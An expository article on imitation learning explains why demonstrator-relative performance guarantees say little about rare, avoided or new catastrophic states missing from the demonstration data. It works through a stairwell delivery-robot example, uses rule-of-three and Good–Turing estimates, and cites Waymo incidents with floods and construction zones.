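# Rare catastrophic states missing from demonstration data, and what guarantees for learned policies can say about them

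## Learning from demonstrations and the guarantees that come with it

Imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a skill from recordings of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person steering a robot with a joystick, a scripted controller or another trained system. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", though the mathematics rarely requires expertise. The computer learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state of the world it might encounter.

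People can often show a task more easily than they can specify it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, the curb, pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both were competent drivers, they did not believe they could confidently write down how much weight each factor should get. Demonstrations can also be safer than trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that letting a robot explore on its own can be expensive or dangerous.

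Recorded demonstrations will often not include a dangerous situation that occurs once in many thousands of runs, but that situation may still arise when the learned policy is in use. Imitation methods frequently come with a mathematical guarantee that the policy will perform nearly as well as the demonstrator. It is not obvious what such a guarantee implies about the policy's performance in a situation that nobody recorded.

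### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker acts step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. Take a delivery robot that travels along a corridor, past an open stairwell. Its state, s, is everything relevant to its next decision, which here means its position and whether the door opposite the stairs is open. Its action, a, is its next move. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the state becomes s′ after action a in state s. The model assumes that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Real machines often see only part of the state, as Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, and then the assumption may not hold.

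An episode is one run of the task, H steps long, and H is the horizon. A demonstration is the record of one episode, (s₁, a₁), …, (s_H, a_H), and the learner receives N of them. At each step the robot earns a reward r(s, a), a number that is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. It varies from trip to trip, so theorists compare policies by its average, the expected return:

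J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

Here π is the policy and E is an average over all episodes π might produce. Some authors use costs instead of rewards, or shrink later rewards by a discount factor.

How often a policy is in each state matters as much as what it does there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take the probability d_π^t(s) that policy π is in state s at step t, and average it over the episode:

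d_π(s) = (1/H) × [ d_π^1(s) + d_π^2(s) + … + d_π^H(s) ]

That average is the visitation distribution of π. Its support is the set of states that π has any chance of reaching, those where d_π(s) > 0. The expected return J equals H times the average one-step reward under d_π, so a state that π almost never visits adds almost nothing to J unless the reward there is enormous. Hazard states are the exception. In a hazard state, some available action leads to catastrophe, an irreversible loss whose size, C, may be thousands of times larger than any ordinary reward.

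### Two routes from demonstrations to a policy

Gammelli and colleagues describe two main strategies for reproducing a demonstrator's behavior: copying the actions directly (behavior cloning), or working out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then planning for that (inverse reinforcement learning).

Behavior cloning is supervised learning in which each recorded state is an input and the demonstrator's action is the correct label. The engineer picks a family of policies, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and searches it for the policy with the smallest loss on the recordings. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the average of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a), which is small when the policy puts high probability on what the demonstrator did. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common choice is the squared distance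 between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. The calculation uses neither a reward nor a transition rule.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that in a state that never came up during learning, the learner has no prior knowledge of what the demonstrator would do and is essentially forced to act arbitrarily. Their analysis uses a finite set of states and does not assume that any of them are similar. A neural network does generalize, so a robot trained by imitation will do something at the edge of the stairs related to what worked in the corridor. That may even be the right thing, but nothing in the training has checked it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot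 meets. The robot may meet states that the demonstrator never did, because its own small errors carry it off the demonstrated path (covariate shift). Interactive methods such as DAgger collect the demonstrator's advice in those states too.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, defined the problem of inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The learner then computes a policy that earns a high return under that reward function. To do this, it needs the transition rule, a simulator or more experience of the environment.

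Gammelli and colleagues contrast the two approaches with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has a few example drives to learn from. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and can fail at intersections the driver never visited. A method that learns a reward might infer that the driver prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply that preference to streets missing from the example drives. This is an advantage in unfamiliar states, because a reward function assigns a value to every state, demonstrated or not.

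The value may be wrong, however, because many reward functions explain the same behavior. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Algorithms therefore add a criterion for choosing among the candidates. Some look for a reward under which the demonstrator beats other policies by the widest margin, and others look for the explanation that fits the data while assuming as little else as possible. Neither criterion provides evidence about how bad it is to fall down the stairs. Recordings of a robot that keeps to the middle of the corridor fit both a reward in which falling is a disaster and one in which the stairs are merely off the robot's route.

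### The form of the guarantee

Write π_D for the demonstrator's policy and π_L for the learner's. A demonstrator-relative guarantee then has this form:

with probability at least 1 − δ, J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest shortfall in expected return that the guarantee allows, and 1 − δ is the confidence. Abbeel and Ng proved a guarantee of this type. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as the lane the car is in or whether it has just hit another car. Their method matches the demonstrator's expected feature counts, which are the average totals of those features over an episode. With enough demonstrations, the bound holds whatever the true weights are, so the method doesn't have to recover them.

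Guarantees for behavior cloning have much the same form. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the same gap, assuming that the family of policies the learner searches includes the demonstrator's. Rajaraman and colleagues leave out δ and bound the average gap over all the data sets the learner might have received. The theorems have different conditions, but in each one ε shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

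The confidence level accounts for chance in which demonstrations were recorded. If an engineer repeatedly collected N fresh demonstrations and retrained the policy, the gap would exceed ε in at most a fraction δ of those attempts. A confidence of 95% does not mean that 95% of trips go well, because individual trips enter the guarantee only through J, which is an average.

Even bounds that aim at the worst case can rely on average returns. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) wanted a high-confidence bound on a learned policy's performance before deployment, for example in a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. Their method samples many reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations, computes how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy under each one, and reports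 a high percentile of those shortfalls. The percentile is taken over reward functions, and the shortfall for each one is still a difference between two average returns.

Two policies with the same average cost can differ greatly in their worst episodes. *RAIL* (2017) compared the distribution of costs per episode for demonstrators and for policies from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot easily distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's. On several control tasks, the learned policies had heavier tails, meaning more episodes of very high cost. To reduce these, the paper minimizes the average cost of the worst episodes alongside the usual objective. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) argues more generally that a learner trained only on averages cannot meet the goal of matching the demonstrator's risk.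 Neither paper's remedy creates data, so if a hazard never occurred in the episodes used to estimate the tail, the estimate will not include it.

The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator, which Foster and colleagues treat as an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng illustrated this in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the style they named "Nasty", the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policy copied this faithfully and so succeeded on the demonstrator's own terms, with a collision feature that averaged 0.133, compared with 0.117 for the demonstrator.

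Their "Nice" driver, who put avoiding collisions first, is perhaps more instructive. The demonstrator's collision average was 0.0000 and the learned policy's was 0.0001. The difference between the averages is negligible, but it means that the learned policy sometimes hits other cars, which the demonstrator never did.

Brown and Niekum avoid depending on a fallible demonstrator by comparing the learner with the best policy under the demonstrator's reward. This requires a model of how the demonstrator's choices reflect that reward, including how often the demonstrator picks an inferior action.

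### The delivery robot and the open door

In the robot example, each trip lasts 100 steps, and a completed delivery is worth 1. On 1 trip in 10,000, whatever the robot's policy, the open door opposite the stairwell blocks most of the corridor and forces the robot to the edge of the stairs for one step. The demonstrator knows the safe action there, takes it and finishes the delivery. A wrong action sends the robot down the stairs permanently, and the trip scores 1,000 less than a completed one.

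A careless policy can also drift to the edge through its own steering errors while the door is closed, which the demonstrator never does. So the edge with the door closed is in the careless policy's support but not the demonstrator's, whereas the edge with the door open is in the support of every policy, including the demonstrator's.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Horizon, H | 100 steps |
| Reward for a delivery | 1 |
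| Trips on which the door is open | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a fall, C | 1,000 |
| Demonstrator's expected return | 1 |
| Expected return of a policy that falls at every open door and otherwise matches the demonstrator | 0.9 |

The expected loss in the last row is 0.1 per trip, which is a loss of 1,000 multiplied by its probability of 1 in 10,000. The policy in that row agrees with the demonstrator on all but one step in a million under the demonstrator's visitation distribution, so its imitation error is very small. Its expected return is exactly the same as that of a harmless policy that never falls but fails to deliver one parcel in ten. Both policies satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.1. Over 10,000 trips, however, the harmless policy loses about a thousand deliveries, while the other has a 63% chance of falling down the stairs at least once.

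A smaller ε does separate them. The demonstrator gets the maximum return of 1 on every trip, so no policy can make up for its falls by doing better elsewhere, and a valid ε limits the chance of a fall per trip to ε/1,000. With ε = 0.01, that is at most 1 in 100,000, or one fall for every ten open doors. A guarantee about average return can therefore still be useful against catastrophe, as long as the return reflects how bad a fall is and ε is small relative to that loss.

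How much loss a given ε allows depends on the scale of the rewards. Abbeel and Ng, for instance, assume that no single reward exceeds 1 in size. To fit a fall into that range, the robot's owner must divide all rewards by 1,000, which makes a delivery worth 0.001. Even an ε of 0.01 then allows a loss of ten deliveries per trip, so the robot could fall on 1 trip in 100 without violating the bound.

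Suppose the demonstrator records N trips, and the door is closed on every trip. The learner trains on those recordings, and a theorem supplies an ε. When the robot first reaches the edge of the stairs, because a door blocked its way or because it wandered there, does that ε give any reason to expect that it will not fall?

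## How dangerous states come to be missing, and how much is missing

Whether more recordings would help depends partly on why the existing ones don't include the edge of the stairs. The door may have stayed closed during those trips, the demonstrator may steer too well ever to drift toward the stairs, or the danger may not have existed yet. More recordings would eventually show an open door, but not a mistake that the demonstrator never makes or a hazard that appears only later.

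### Rare, avoided and new states

A rare state is one that any policy occasionally reaches but that happens to be missing from the sample. An example is the edge of the stairs with the door open, which a long enough recording will include.

An avoided state is missing because the demonstrator is skilled enough to stay out of it, as with the edge when the door is closed. If the demonstrator never goes there, a million demonstrations will be no more likely to show it than ten. In practice, a person with a joystick might drift there once in ten million trips. But if the learned policy drifts there once in a thousand, we can't estimate how often it will reach the state from how often the state appears in the recordings.

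A new state can arise only if conditions change after the recording. Suppose the building's owner later hires a cleaner who mops the landing, and the robot's wheels slip on the wet floor beside the stairs. No policy could have reached that state under the old transition rule. Milder changes are probably more common. For example, a worn spring might leave the door open on 1 trip in 100. The open door was already possible, but every earlier estimate of its frequency is now wrong.

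### Floods, road works and a blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has documented incidents that illustrate all three kinds. The documents do not describe how Waymo trained its software, so they are not evidence that missing data caused the failures.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane that month and that the water swept it into a creek. Approaching a flood is a rare state for any driver, while being in deep water is closer to an avoided state, because a careful driver stops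 or turns around.

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from times and places with a high risk of flooding. This is sensible, but it also means that the fleet will record fewer floods, so they will be scarce in its data partly because the cars avoid them. The cars can still encounter floods, however. A month later, one got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flash-flood alerts that Waymo relies on.

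Freeway construction zones are a clearer example of an avoided state. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Recordings of careful drivers would contain many views of such cones from the open lanes, but hardly any from inside the closed ones. Waymo's software update included a rule to slow down when the car detects that it may already be in a construction zone, a state that good drivers avoid. Whether a state counts as avoided or new also depends on the data set. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to Fox News, and a freeway construction zone would be a new state for software that had only driven on city streets.

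The blackout that hit San Francisco in December 2025 produced another new state, a citywide queue of Waymo cars awaiting confirmation to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic signals, treating them as four-way stops. Waymo had designed for dark signals, which are rare, but its cars sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed, and so many asked at once that a queue formed and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had set up this procedure early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. A small fleet could hardly have produced such a queue, so its recordings would not have contained one.

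### How many demonstrations it takes to see a rare state

For rare states, simple arithmetic gives the size of the problem. If an event has probability p on each trip, and trips are independent, then a single trip misses it with probability 1 − p, and N trips all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N

For the open door, p is 1 in 10,000, and 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.90. About nine in ten engineers who recorded 1,000 trips would have no example of the open door. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one, an engineer needs (1 − p)^N to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 30,000 trips. Those recordings would contain three open doors on average.

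The independence assumption fails if open doors come in clusters, as they would if the door tends to be open on days when someone is moving furniture. In that case, 1,000 trips from one quiet week provide much less information than 1,000 trips spread over a year. Steps within a trip are not independent either, so 1,000 trips of 100 steps each give 1,000 chances to find the door open, not 100,000.

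### What a clean record shows

In practice the engineer does not know p, and has to reason backward from the recordings. Suppose that 1,000 trips contain no open door. If p were 1%, a record that clean would occur about once in 23,000 attempts, so the engineer can confidently rule out a value that high. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

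(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 1,000 clean trips, the limit is 0.3%, thirty times the door's true rate. At that rate, a robot that falls at every open door would lose an average of 3 per trip, three times what a delivery is worth, so the clean record is consistent with a robot that does far more harm than good.

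The same reasoning extends to records with some failures, and the general version is called the Clopper–Pearson limit. With one failure in 1,000 trips, the 95% limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to test finished policies whose vendor does not reveal how they work. The method requires independent episodes, so *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before each one.

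### The total probability of everything unseen

The rule of three applies to an event that the engineer has thought of in advance. A building has many hazards, and nobody has a full list. Adding up separate limits does not help, because limits of 0.3% on each of 400 unseen hazards add up to 120%. The engineer also cannot apply the rule to "any hazard missing from the recordings" as a single event, because that event is absent from the recordings by definition.

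Statisticians estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything absent from the sample. It is also the chance that something new will appear on the next trip. This matters for imitation because, as Rajaraman and colleagues show, a policy that copies the demonstrator wherever it can does worse than the demonstrator on average only because some trips reach states missing from the demonstrations.

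The standard estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), they developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. It is the share of the sample made up of events seen exactly once:

estimated missing mass = (number of events seen exactly once) / N

We can estimate the missing mass from the hazards that appear exactly once in the demonstrations. To see why, take one hazard with probability p. The chance that N demonstrations all miss it and the next trip then meets it is p(1 − p)^N. The chance that exactly one of the N demonstrations contains it is N × p(1 − p)^(N−1), which becomes p(1 − p)^(N−1) when divided by N. When p is small, the two results are almost equal. Summing the first over all hazards gives the average missing mass, and summing the second gives the average Good–Turing estimate.

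Suppose the building has 500 different hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per trip, and no trip includes more than one of them. Then 5% of all trips include a hazard. After 1,000 demonstrations, each hazard has a 90% chance of being missing from the recordings, so about 452 are missing on average, and about 4.5% of future trips will include one of those. The engineer can't observe this rate directly but can estimate it by counting the hazards that appear exactly once in the recordings. About 50 of the 1,000 demonstrations will contain a hazard, and about 45 hazards will appear exactly once, so the estimate is 45 divided by 1,000, or 4.5%.

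| Demonstrations | Chance that all of them miss the open door | 95% limit on p if the door was never open | Future trips that meet an unseen hazard (500 hazards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.30% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

The first thousand demonstrations thus lower the share of trips that meet an unseen hazard only from 5% to 4.5%. This counts a hazard as covered after one appearance, but a learner may need several examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to account for this by setting a minimum amount of data for each state. If the robot needs to see a hazard twice before it can handle it, then after 1,000 demonstrations 4.98% of trips still meet a hazard it cannot handle.

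The Good–Turing estimate works best when there are many hazards. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/N for N demonstrations, which means a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 demonstrations. For a single hazard, the estimate can be misleading. If the stairwell door is the only danger and the demonstrations never show it open, no event appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero when the true missing mass is 1 in 10,000. If they show it open once, the estimate is 1 in 1,000 when the true missing mass is zero. These errors average out over many data sets, but an engineer usually has only one.

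Before estimating the missing mass, the engineer must also decide which states count as the same event. No two camera images are identical, so if every image is its own event, each appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is 100%. But a category as broad as "near the stairs" could group dangerous states with safe ones.

An engineer who checks the numbers every day and stops recording when they look good will tend to stop on a day when chance has made them look too good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the missing mass that stays valid under such repeated checking.

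### Why these estimates do not cover avoided and new states

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the trips being predicted. Here the sample is the demonstrator's trips through the building as it was at the time. The wet landing and the edge of the stairs with the door closed have zero probability in that distribution, so they add nothing to the missing mass. Even if an engineer kept recording until the true missing mass was zero, the learned policy might still drift to the edge on 1 trip in 50.

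Test runs of the learned policy are better at revealing states that the demonstrators avoided. If the robot steers itself to the edge on 1 trip in 50, a few hundred test trips will almost certainly show it, and a limit calculated from those trips accounts for it. GS and colleagues test policies this way. On a real staircase, however, a test can destroy the robot.

Test runs do not solve the problem of new states, because they too take place under particular conditions. GS and colleagues vary the conditions by adding noise to the policy's observations and actions, and calculate a separate limit for each noise level. These limits cover only the changes that the tester thought to simulate, so they would not cover a wet floor unless the tester had included one.

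### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them, which makes learning difficult even when the data include some of these events.

At each training step, the computer works out how each example in a batch would change the neural network's parameters, then moves the parameters in the average direction. Liu and Feng assume that, where safety is concerned, the contributions of ordinary examples average out to zero, so only the critical examples carry useful information. But the ordinary examples still add random noise, and there are vastly more of them. If critical examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the ordinary contributions were set to zero. The robot is at the edge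 with the door open on one step in a million, so the variance would be at least a million times larger.

That factor depends on the further assumption that ordinary examples affect the network's parameters about as strongly as critical ones do. Liu and Feng find this plausible mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are still close to random. Once a network handles the corridor well, further corridor examples change it only slightly, so the noise late in training is probably much smaller than the formula suggests.

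The obvious remedy is to train only on critical examples, but someone has to identify them first. According to Liu and Feng, crashes are not enough, because the learner also needs near misses in which the driver avoided a crash. This is a particular problem for imitation, since a skilled demonstrator has few near misses to record. In Bai, Yang and colleagues' *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024), ordinary examples outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. The data for one of their two test cases, a simulated lunar lander, came from a well-trained controller, so the controller's skill presumably accounts for some of the imbalance. Their method filters out the obviously ordinary examples in stages, then trains on the rest.

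Liu and Feng estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would have one fatal accident in about 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is that safe would take about 300 million miles without a fatality. Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had driven more than 100 million miles fully autonomously.

Autonomous vehicles have achieved good average performance even though dangerous states are rare. Liu and Feng's 2022 judgment that they were still significantly less safe than human drivers is now dated. Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). But the same article describes eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, all after a June software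 update that was supposed to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), and the company suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. While the suspension lasts, its driverless taxis will record no new examples of freeway construction zones.

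## Bounds on expected feature counts

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning applies to totals, such as how often a car collides or how long it stays in each lane, rather than to individual states. The learner's totals can match the demonstrator's even if the learner visits states the demonstrator never did, so a state missing from the recordings does not obviously invalidate the proof. Whether the guarantee limits what the robot does at the edge of the stairs depends on the guarantee's assumptions about the reward and the environment, and on how small a tolerance ε the engineer can achieve.

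### From feature counts to returns

A feature is a number that the engineer can measure in every state. Suppose the delivery robot has ten of them. One is 1 at the step when the robot completes its delivery and 0 otherwise, another is 1 at the step when it falls, and the rest record things like the share of the trip it spends on the left of the corridor. The expected feature count μᵢ(π) is the average total of feature φᵢ over a trip under policy π:

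μᵢ(π) = E[ φᵢ(s₁) + φᵢ(s₂) + … + φᵢ(s_H) ]

To keep the arithmetic simple, scale the features so that no total exceeds 1. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the k features, r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s). The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected return is the same weighted sum of the feature counts:

J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π)

For the robot, a delivery has weight 1 and a fall has weight −999. A trip that ends in a fall also misses its delivery, so it scores 1,000 less than a completed trip. The policy that falls at every open door averages 0.9999 deliveries and 0.0001 falls per trip, so its expected return is 0.9, as in the earlier table.

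Now write dᵢ for the demonstrator's count of feature i minus the learner's. Subtracting one return from the other gives

J(π_D) − J(π_L) = w₁d₁ + … + w_kd_k

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this sum is at most the length of the list of weights times the length of the list of differences, where "length" means the square root of the sum of squares. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the length of the weights is also at most 1. If the length of the differences is at most ε, the two returns therefore differ by at most ε. The proof doesn't depend on the particular weights, so it holds for every reward of this form. A 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues still presents essentially this argument.

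Brown and Niekum derive a tighter version. The worst possible reward for the learner puts all the weight on the single feature whose counts differ most, so the loss can't exceed that one difference:

|J(π_D) − J(π_L)| ≤ the largest |dᵢ|

If the weights add up to more than 1, the bound is the right-hand side multiplied by their total. For the policy that falls at every open door, the largest difference in feature counts is 0.0001 and the weights total 1,000, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the true loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz version gives about 0.14, even if only the delivery and fall counts differ.

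A valid bound can still rank a safe policy below a dangerous one. Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of collision-free driving in a simulator, with random lane changes, and ranked three policies by the largest difference in expected feature counts. A safe driver that preferred the right lane had the worst bound, 5.51. A policy that actively tried to hit other cars had a bound of 4.11, and one that ignored them had 1.93. Cars spend much less time colliding than occupying a lane, so the largest difference was in lane use. If the demonstrator cared only about lanes, the safe driver would be the worst of the three, and a valid bound has to cover that case.

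### How the learner matches the counts

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature counts. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats that policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to a collection. It repeats this until no weights give the demonstrator a margin of more than ε over every policy in the collection. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure geometrically. The counts that policies can achieve form a many-sided solid, and the algorithm moves step by step toward the point in it closest to the demonstrator's counts.

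That point usually corresponds to a mixture of policies. The robot draws one at random at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. Since the guarantee covers the average over the mixture, every count could match to within 0.01 even if the mixture gives a 1% chance to a policy that falls on every trip. Alternatively, Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and pick one, as they did in their driving experiments. A designer would surely notice a policy that always falls, but probably not one that falls only when the door is open.

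Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that a learner that matches feature counts will do almost as well as the demonstrator but also almost as badly. They turn the problem into a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights. The learner tries to maximize its advantage over the demonstrator under the least favorable weights:

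maximize over π the minimum over w of [ J(π) − J(π_D) ]

The value of this game is never negative, because for any given weights some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. It can be positive because the engineer declares in advance which features are good and which are bad, so the opponent can't choose a reward that favors collisions. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the game-theoretic method had no collisions. Another demonstrator drove as fast as possible and was indifferent to collisions. The game-theoretic method only cut that demonstrator's collision rate from 1.1 per second to 0.5, presumably because a slower policy would have done worse than the demonstrator under a reward for speed alone.

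The game offers less improvement for the delivery robot, because its demonstrator completes every delivery and never falls. No policy can do better, so the guarantee is again only a shortfall of at most ε.

### Whether a feature marks the fall

Suppose that none of the features distinguishes a robot lying at the foot of the stairs from one parked beside them. No choice of weights can give the two states different rewards, so the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features and the theorem does not apply. The engineer could still compute the feature counts, though, and they would look excellent. A policy that falls at every open door still completes 0.9999 deliveries per trip, so if delivery is the only feature with any weight, the policy's apparent loss is 0.0001 per trip, a thousandth of the real loss.

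Abbeel and Ng allow for imperfect features. If the reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest residual in any state. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the extra allowance is at least twice that residual times the effective length of an episode. Zahavy and colleagues note that this length is H for fixed-length episodes. A parked robot earns 0 and a fallen one earns −999, so a weighted sum that gives both the same value is off by at least 499.5 for one of them. Over 100 steps, the allowance comes to about 100,000 deliveries per trip, a hundred times the loss from a fall. Recordings can't show that the largest residual is small, because it is a maximum over all states, including those that nobody has visited.

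Newer methods rely on similar assumptions. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trains policies using language labels for actions. Its analysis assumes that the long-run value of an action is linear in the features, and that two actions have different labels whenever their reward-relevant features differ. This has to hold in every state, so at the edge of the stairs the labels would need to distinguish a safe move from a fatal one, even if the edge never appeared in training.

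*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example in which the learned reward fails to distinguish unsafe states from their neighbors. The learner crosses an 8-by-8 grid, using four features that measure closeness to the cells with the highest and lowest rewards. It was trained on 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The learned reward identified the goal but not the unsafe cells. The resulting policy entered an unsafe cell within 64 steps 82.6% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the demonstrator's policy.

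This is consistent with the theorem. A fair sample of 10,000 runs from that demonstrator would have contained about 2,460 that entered an unsafe cell, so the demonstrations must have been selected for success, and their average counts were not the demonstrator's true counts. Such selection is common in practice because, as Zhou and Li point out, people tend to demonstrate how a task works and not how it fails, partly because a failure might wreck the machine.

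### Whether the model includes the door

Abbeel and Ng assume that the algorithm has the transition rule, which it needs to compute the learner's feature counts. Suppose the robot's model of the building is right and one feature marks a fall. The learner's fall count is then exactly its probability of falling on a trip. This includes trips when the door is open, even if it was closed in every recording. The demonstrator's count is 0, so a learner whose counts match to within ε falls on at most a fraction ε of its trips. In this case, the guarantee limits the learner's behavior in a state missing from the demonstrations.

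The limit, however, comes almost entirely from the model and the feature rather than from the demonstrations. An engineer with a correct model could calculate any policy's fall rate without recording any trips. Zhou and Li's remedy for their grid uses this kind of calculation. The user lists the unsafe cells and sets a maximum probability of entering them, and a program called a model checker computes that probability for each candidate policy. The final policy's probability was 19.0% when the maximum was 20%, and 4.2% when it was 5%. Syed and Schapire also ran a version of their method with no demonstrator, and it produced a car that never collided because the features already encoded that collisions are bad.

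If the model leaves out the open door, the same calculation is misleading. The learner's computed counts include no falls at open doors. If the door also stayed closed in the recordings, the demonstrator's estimated counts don't include the open door either. The two sets of counts can then match exactly, giving a computed ε of zero, even for a policy that falls at every open door.

A recording that does show an open door can cause a different problem. Suppose one feature marks being at the edge, and an open door forced the demonstrator there on 1 of 1,000 recorded trips. The learner's model includes no such event, so the learner can match the count only by choosing to go to the edge on an occasional trip. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would give the edge a positive weight to encourage this. In Syed and Schapire's version, the engineer can rule out a positive weight by declaring in advance that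 being at the edge is bad.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds how much a learner can lose when its demonstrations come from an environment with different transition probabilities from its own. The bound multiplies the largest reward by roughly the square of the effective horizon, then by the largest discrepancy in transition probabilities at any state and action. If the only discrepancy is a door that opens once in 10,000 trips, the robot's bound is about 2,000 deliveries per trip, twice the loss from a fall. The bound is tight because some environment does produce a loss that large, but it is too loose to help with a rare catastrophe. As with the residual, the maximum includes states that nobody has visited.

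An engineer who has no model of the environment has to obtain one, for example by letting the learner explore. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study a learner that receives only the demonstrator's features, not its actions. They prove that even with unlimited demonstrations, this learner may need a number of steps in the environment proportional to 1/ε². Such exploration can be dangerous for a real robot, which might have to fall down a staircase to learn what its actions do at the top.

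Syed and Schapire sketch a more cautious approach, which estimates the transition rule from the demonstrations. It uses the estimate only for the states and actions that the demonstrator visited most often, and assumes that everything else leads to a "dead state". This should discourage the learner from steering toward the stairs when the door is closed, because the demonstrator never did so. It can't help if the door was closed on every recorded trip. The demonstrator drove down the corridor many times, so the approach uses the estimate there, and the estimated probability of the door being open is zero.

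### The scale of the rewards

The weights need a fixed scale because, as Brown and Niekum explain, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. We therefore can't tell from behavior alone whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 unit or 1 million. The usual convention is to scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. For the robot, that means dividing every reward by 1,000.

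In those units, a tolerance of 0.01 equals ten deliveries per trip, but a robot can earn at most one per trip. It could therefore satisfy the bound with an expected return of −9.

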